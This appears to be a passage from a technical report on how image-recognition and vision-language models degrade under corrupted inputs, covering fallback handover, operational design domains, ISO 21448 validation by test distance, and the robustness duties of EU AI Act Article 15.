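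Large vision-language models have the same problem to different degrees. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested three of them on Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and motion blur, with a target coverage of 90%. Between severities 1 and 5, average coverage fell from 90.5% to 86.6% for CLIP, from 88.4% to 75.6% for OpenCLIP and from 88.5% to 70.0% for SigLIP. The conformal method in this test keeps adding labels until their combined probability is high enough, so an uncertain model returns a large set. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the sets contained 146 to 271 classes on average. Sets that large are useless as answers, but their size is an obvious warning that a monitoring program could watch for.

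A developer cannot safely choose the most reliable model by testing on clean images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared 16 networks for satellite images. Their average accuracy was 84% on clean images, 34% under severity-3 clouds and 15% under severity-3 sensor noise. Their confidence also became much less reliable under these corruptions. The rank correlation between accuracy on clean and corrupted images was about 0.4 under moderate cloud or motion blur but only 0.05 under moderate sensor noise. Under the strongest noise it was −0.13, so the networks that did best on clean images did, if anything, slightly worse than the others.

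Knowing the corruption in advance doesn't fully solve this either. For the networks that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained on generated snow, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 4 percentage points at severity 2 to about 20 at severity 5.

### Handing over to a person and restricting use

A system that declines to answer needs a fallback, such as a specialist who checks doubtful images in a medical laboratory. If the staff can check 500 of 10,000 images a day, the system can decline at most 5%. In the *Predicted Class Correction* tests, the system would exceed that limit under every condition in the table, and at very low contrast it would send the staff more than 7,500 images. Staff time is most likely to run short when one corruption affects many images at once.

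A person may also respond too slowly for a moving vehicle, or may get no more from a badly damaged picture than the network does. The vehicle then needs a fallback that works without recognising the scene, such as slowing down or stopping safely. A network that adapts at test time may recover some accuracy, but the vehicle still needs a fallback while the network adapts.

Developers can avoid some of these situations by limiting where and when the system operates. The permitted conditions, called its operational design domain, might exclude heavy snow or require a minimum visibility. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested such a limit for models that drive from camera images. A single limit on sensor noise was stricter than necessary in four of six driving scenarios, so the paper recommends a separate limit for each scenario. It also recommends limiting the share of severe failures, since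 two corruptions can cause the same average error in the planned path but very different numbers of dangerous errors.

A limit of this kind works only if the developer foresaw the corruption and the vehicle can measure its strength. Noise and visibility may meet both requirements. For an unlisted corruption, the system has to rely on a general detector of unfamiliar inputs, which has the weaknesses described above.

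### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though no part of the vehicle is faulty. It lists a lack of robustness to changes in sensor input or in the environment as one cause, and describes such causes as particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard applies to emergency intervention systems and to driving automation from level 1, which assists the driver, to level 5, which needs no driver. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which a separate standard covers.

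The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the goal as reducing risk in both the known and unknown hazardous areas.

A corruption can be missing from the training data without being an unknown scenario. A developer who knows about dust storms but has no pictures of one can still simulate them, test for them or exclude them from the operational design domain. The measures in ISO 21448 include restricting a function and handing control to the driver. The standard also warns about inattentive drivers and drivers who wrongly believe the automated system is active, both of which make a handover less safe.

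A manufacturer has to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists exploring real traffic and testing a fleet over long periods among the recommended methods. After release, the manufacturer must monitor vehicles in the field and check whether the original risk estimate was accurate.

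The standard's worked example concerns emergency braking systems that brake when nothing is in the way. Such false braking should be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. If all vehicles together travel a distance $M$ in a year and have $A$ rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is $B = M/A$. The example assumes that false braking follows a Poisson distribution, which means that events are independent and occur at a constant rate. At a rate of one per distance $B$, the probability of no event in a test of length $D$ is

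$$e^{-D/B}.$$

This falls to 5% when $D$ is about $3B$. For example, if $B$ were one million kilometres, a fleet would need to drive about three million kilometres without false braking to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below the benchmark.

Testing by distance does not require a list of corruptions, because the fleet encounters whatever conditions occur on the road. But it gives little evidence about rare conditions. If one kilometre in 10,000 passes through a dust storm, three million kilometres include only about 300 in dust. Errors caused by weather also tend to cluster, which conflicts with the assumption of a constant error rate.

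For highly automated vehicles, the same calculation can require impractically long test distances. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing these distances and concluded that none could fully replace road testing. The British standards body BSI lists ISO's 2022 edition as current but under review.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets a broader duty for high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and some AI in products that other EU laws regulate. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle and be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this.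 Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples.

The duty does not apply yet. Under an amending regulation that the European Union signed on 8 July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

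Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and lists no corruptions to test. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not specify whether the figures must cover damaged inputs. A provider could therefore report high accuracy on clean images without reporting how the system performs in fog. The article directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness, which could make the duty more specific.

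The Act also requires providers of systems that continue to learn in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement may affect networks that keep their test-time updates. The Act separately requires a plan for monitoring high-risk systems after release, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.
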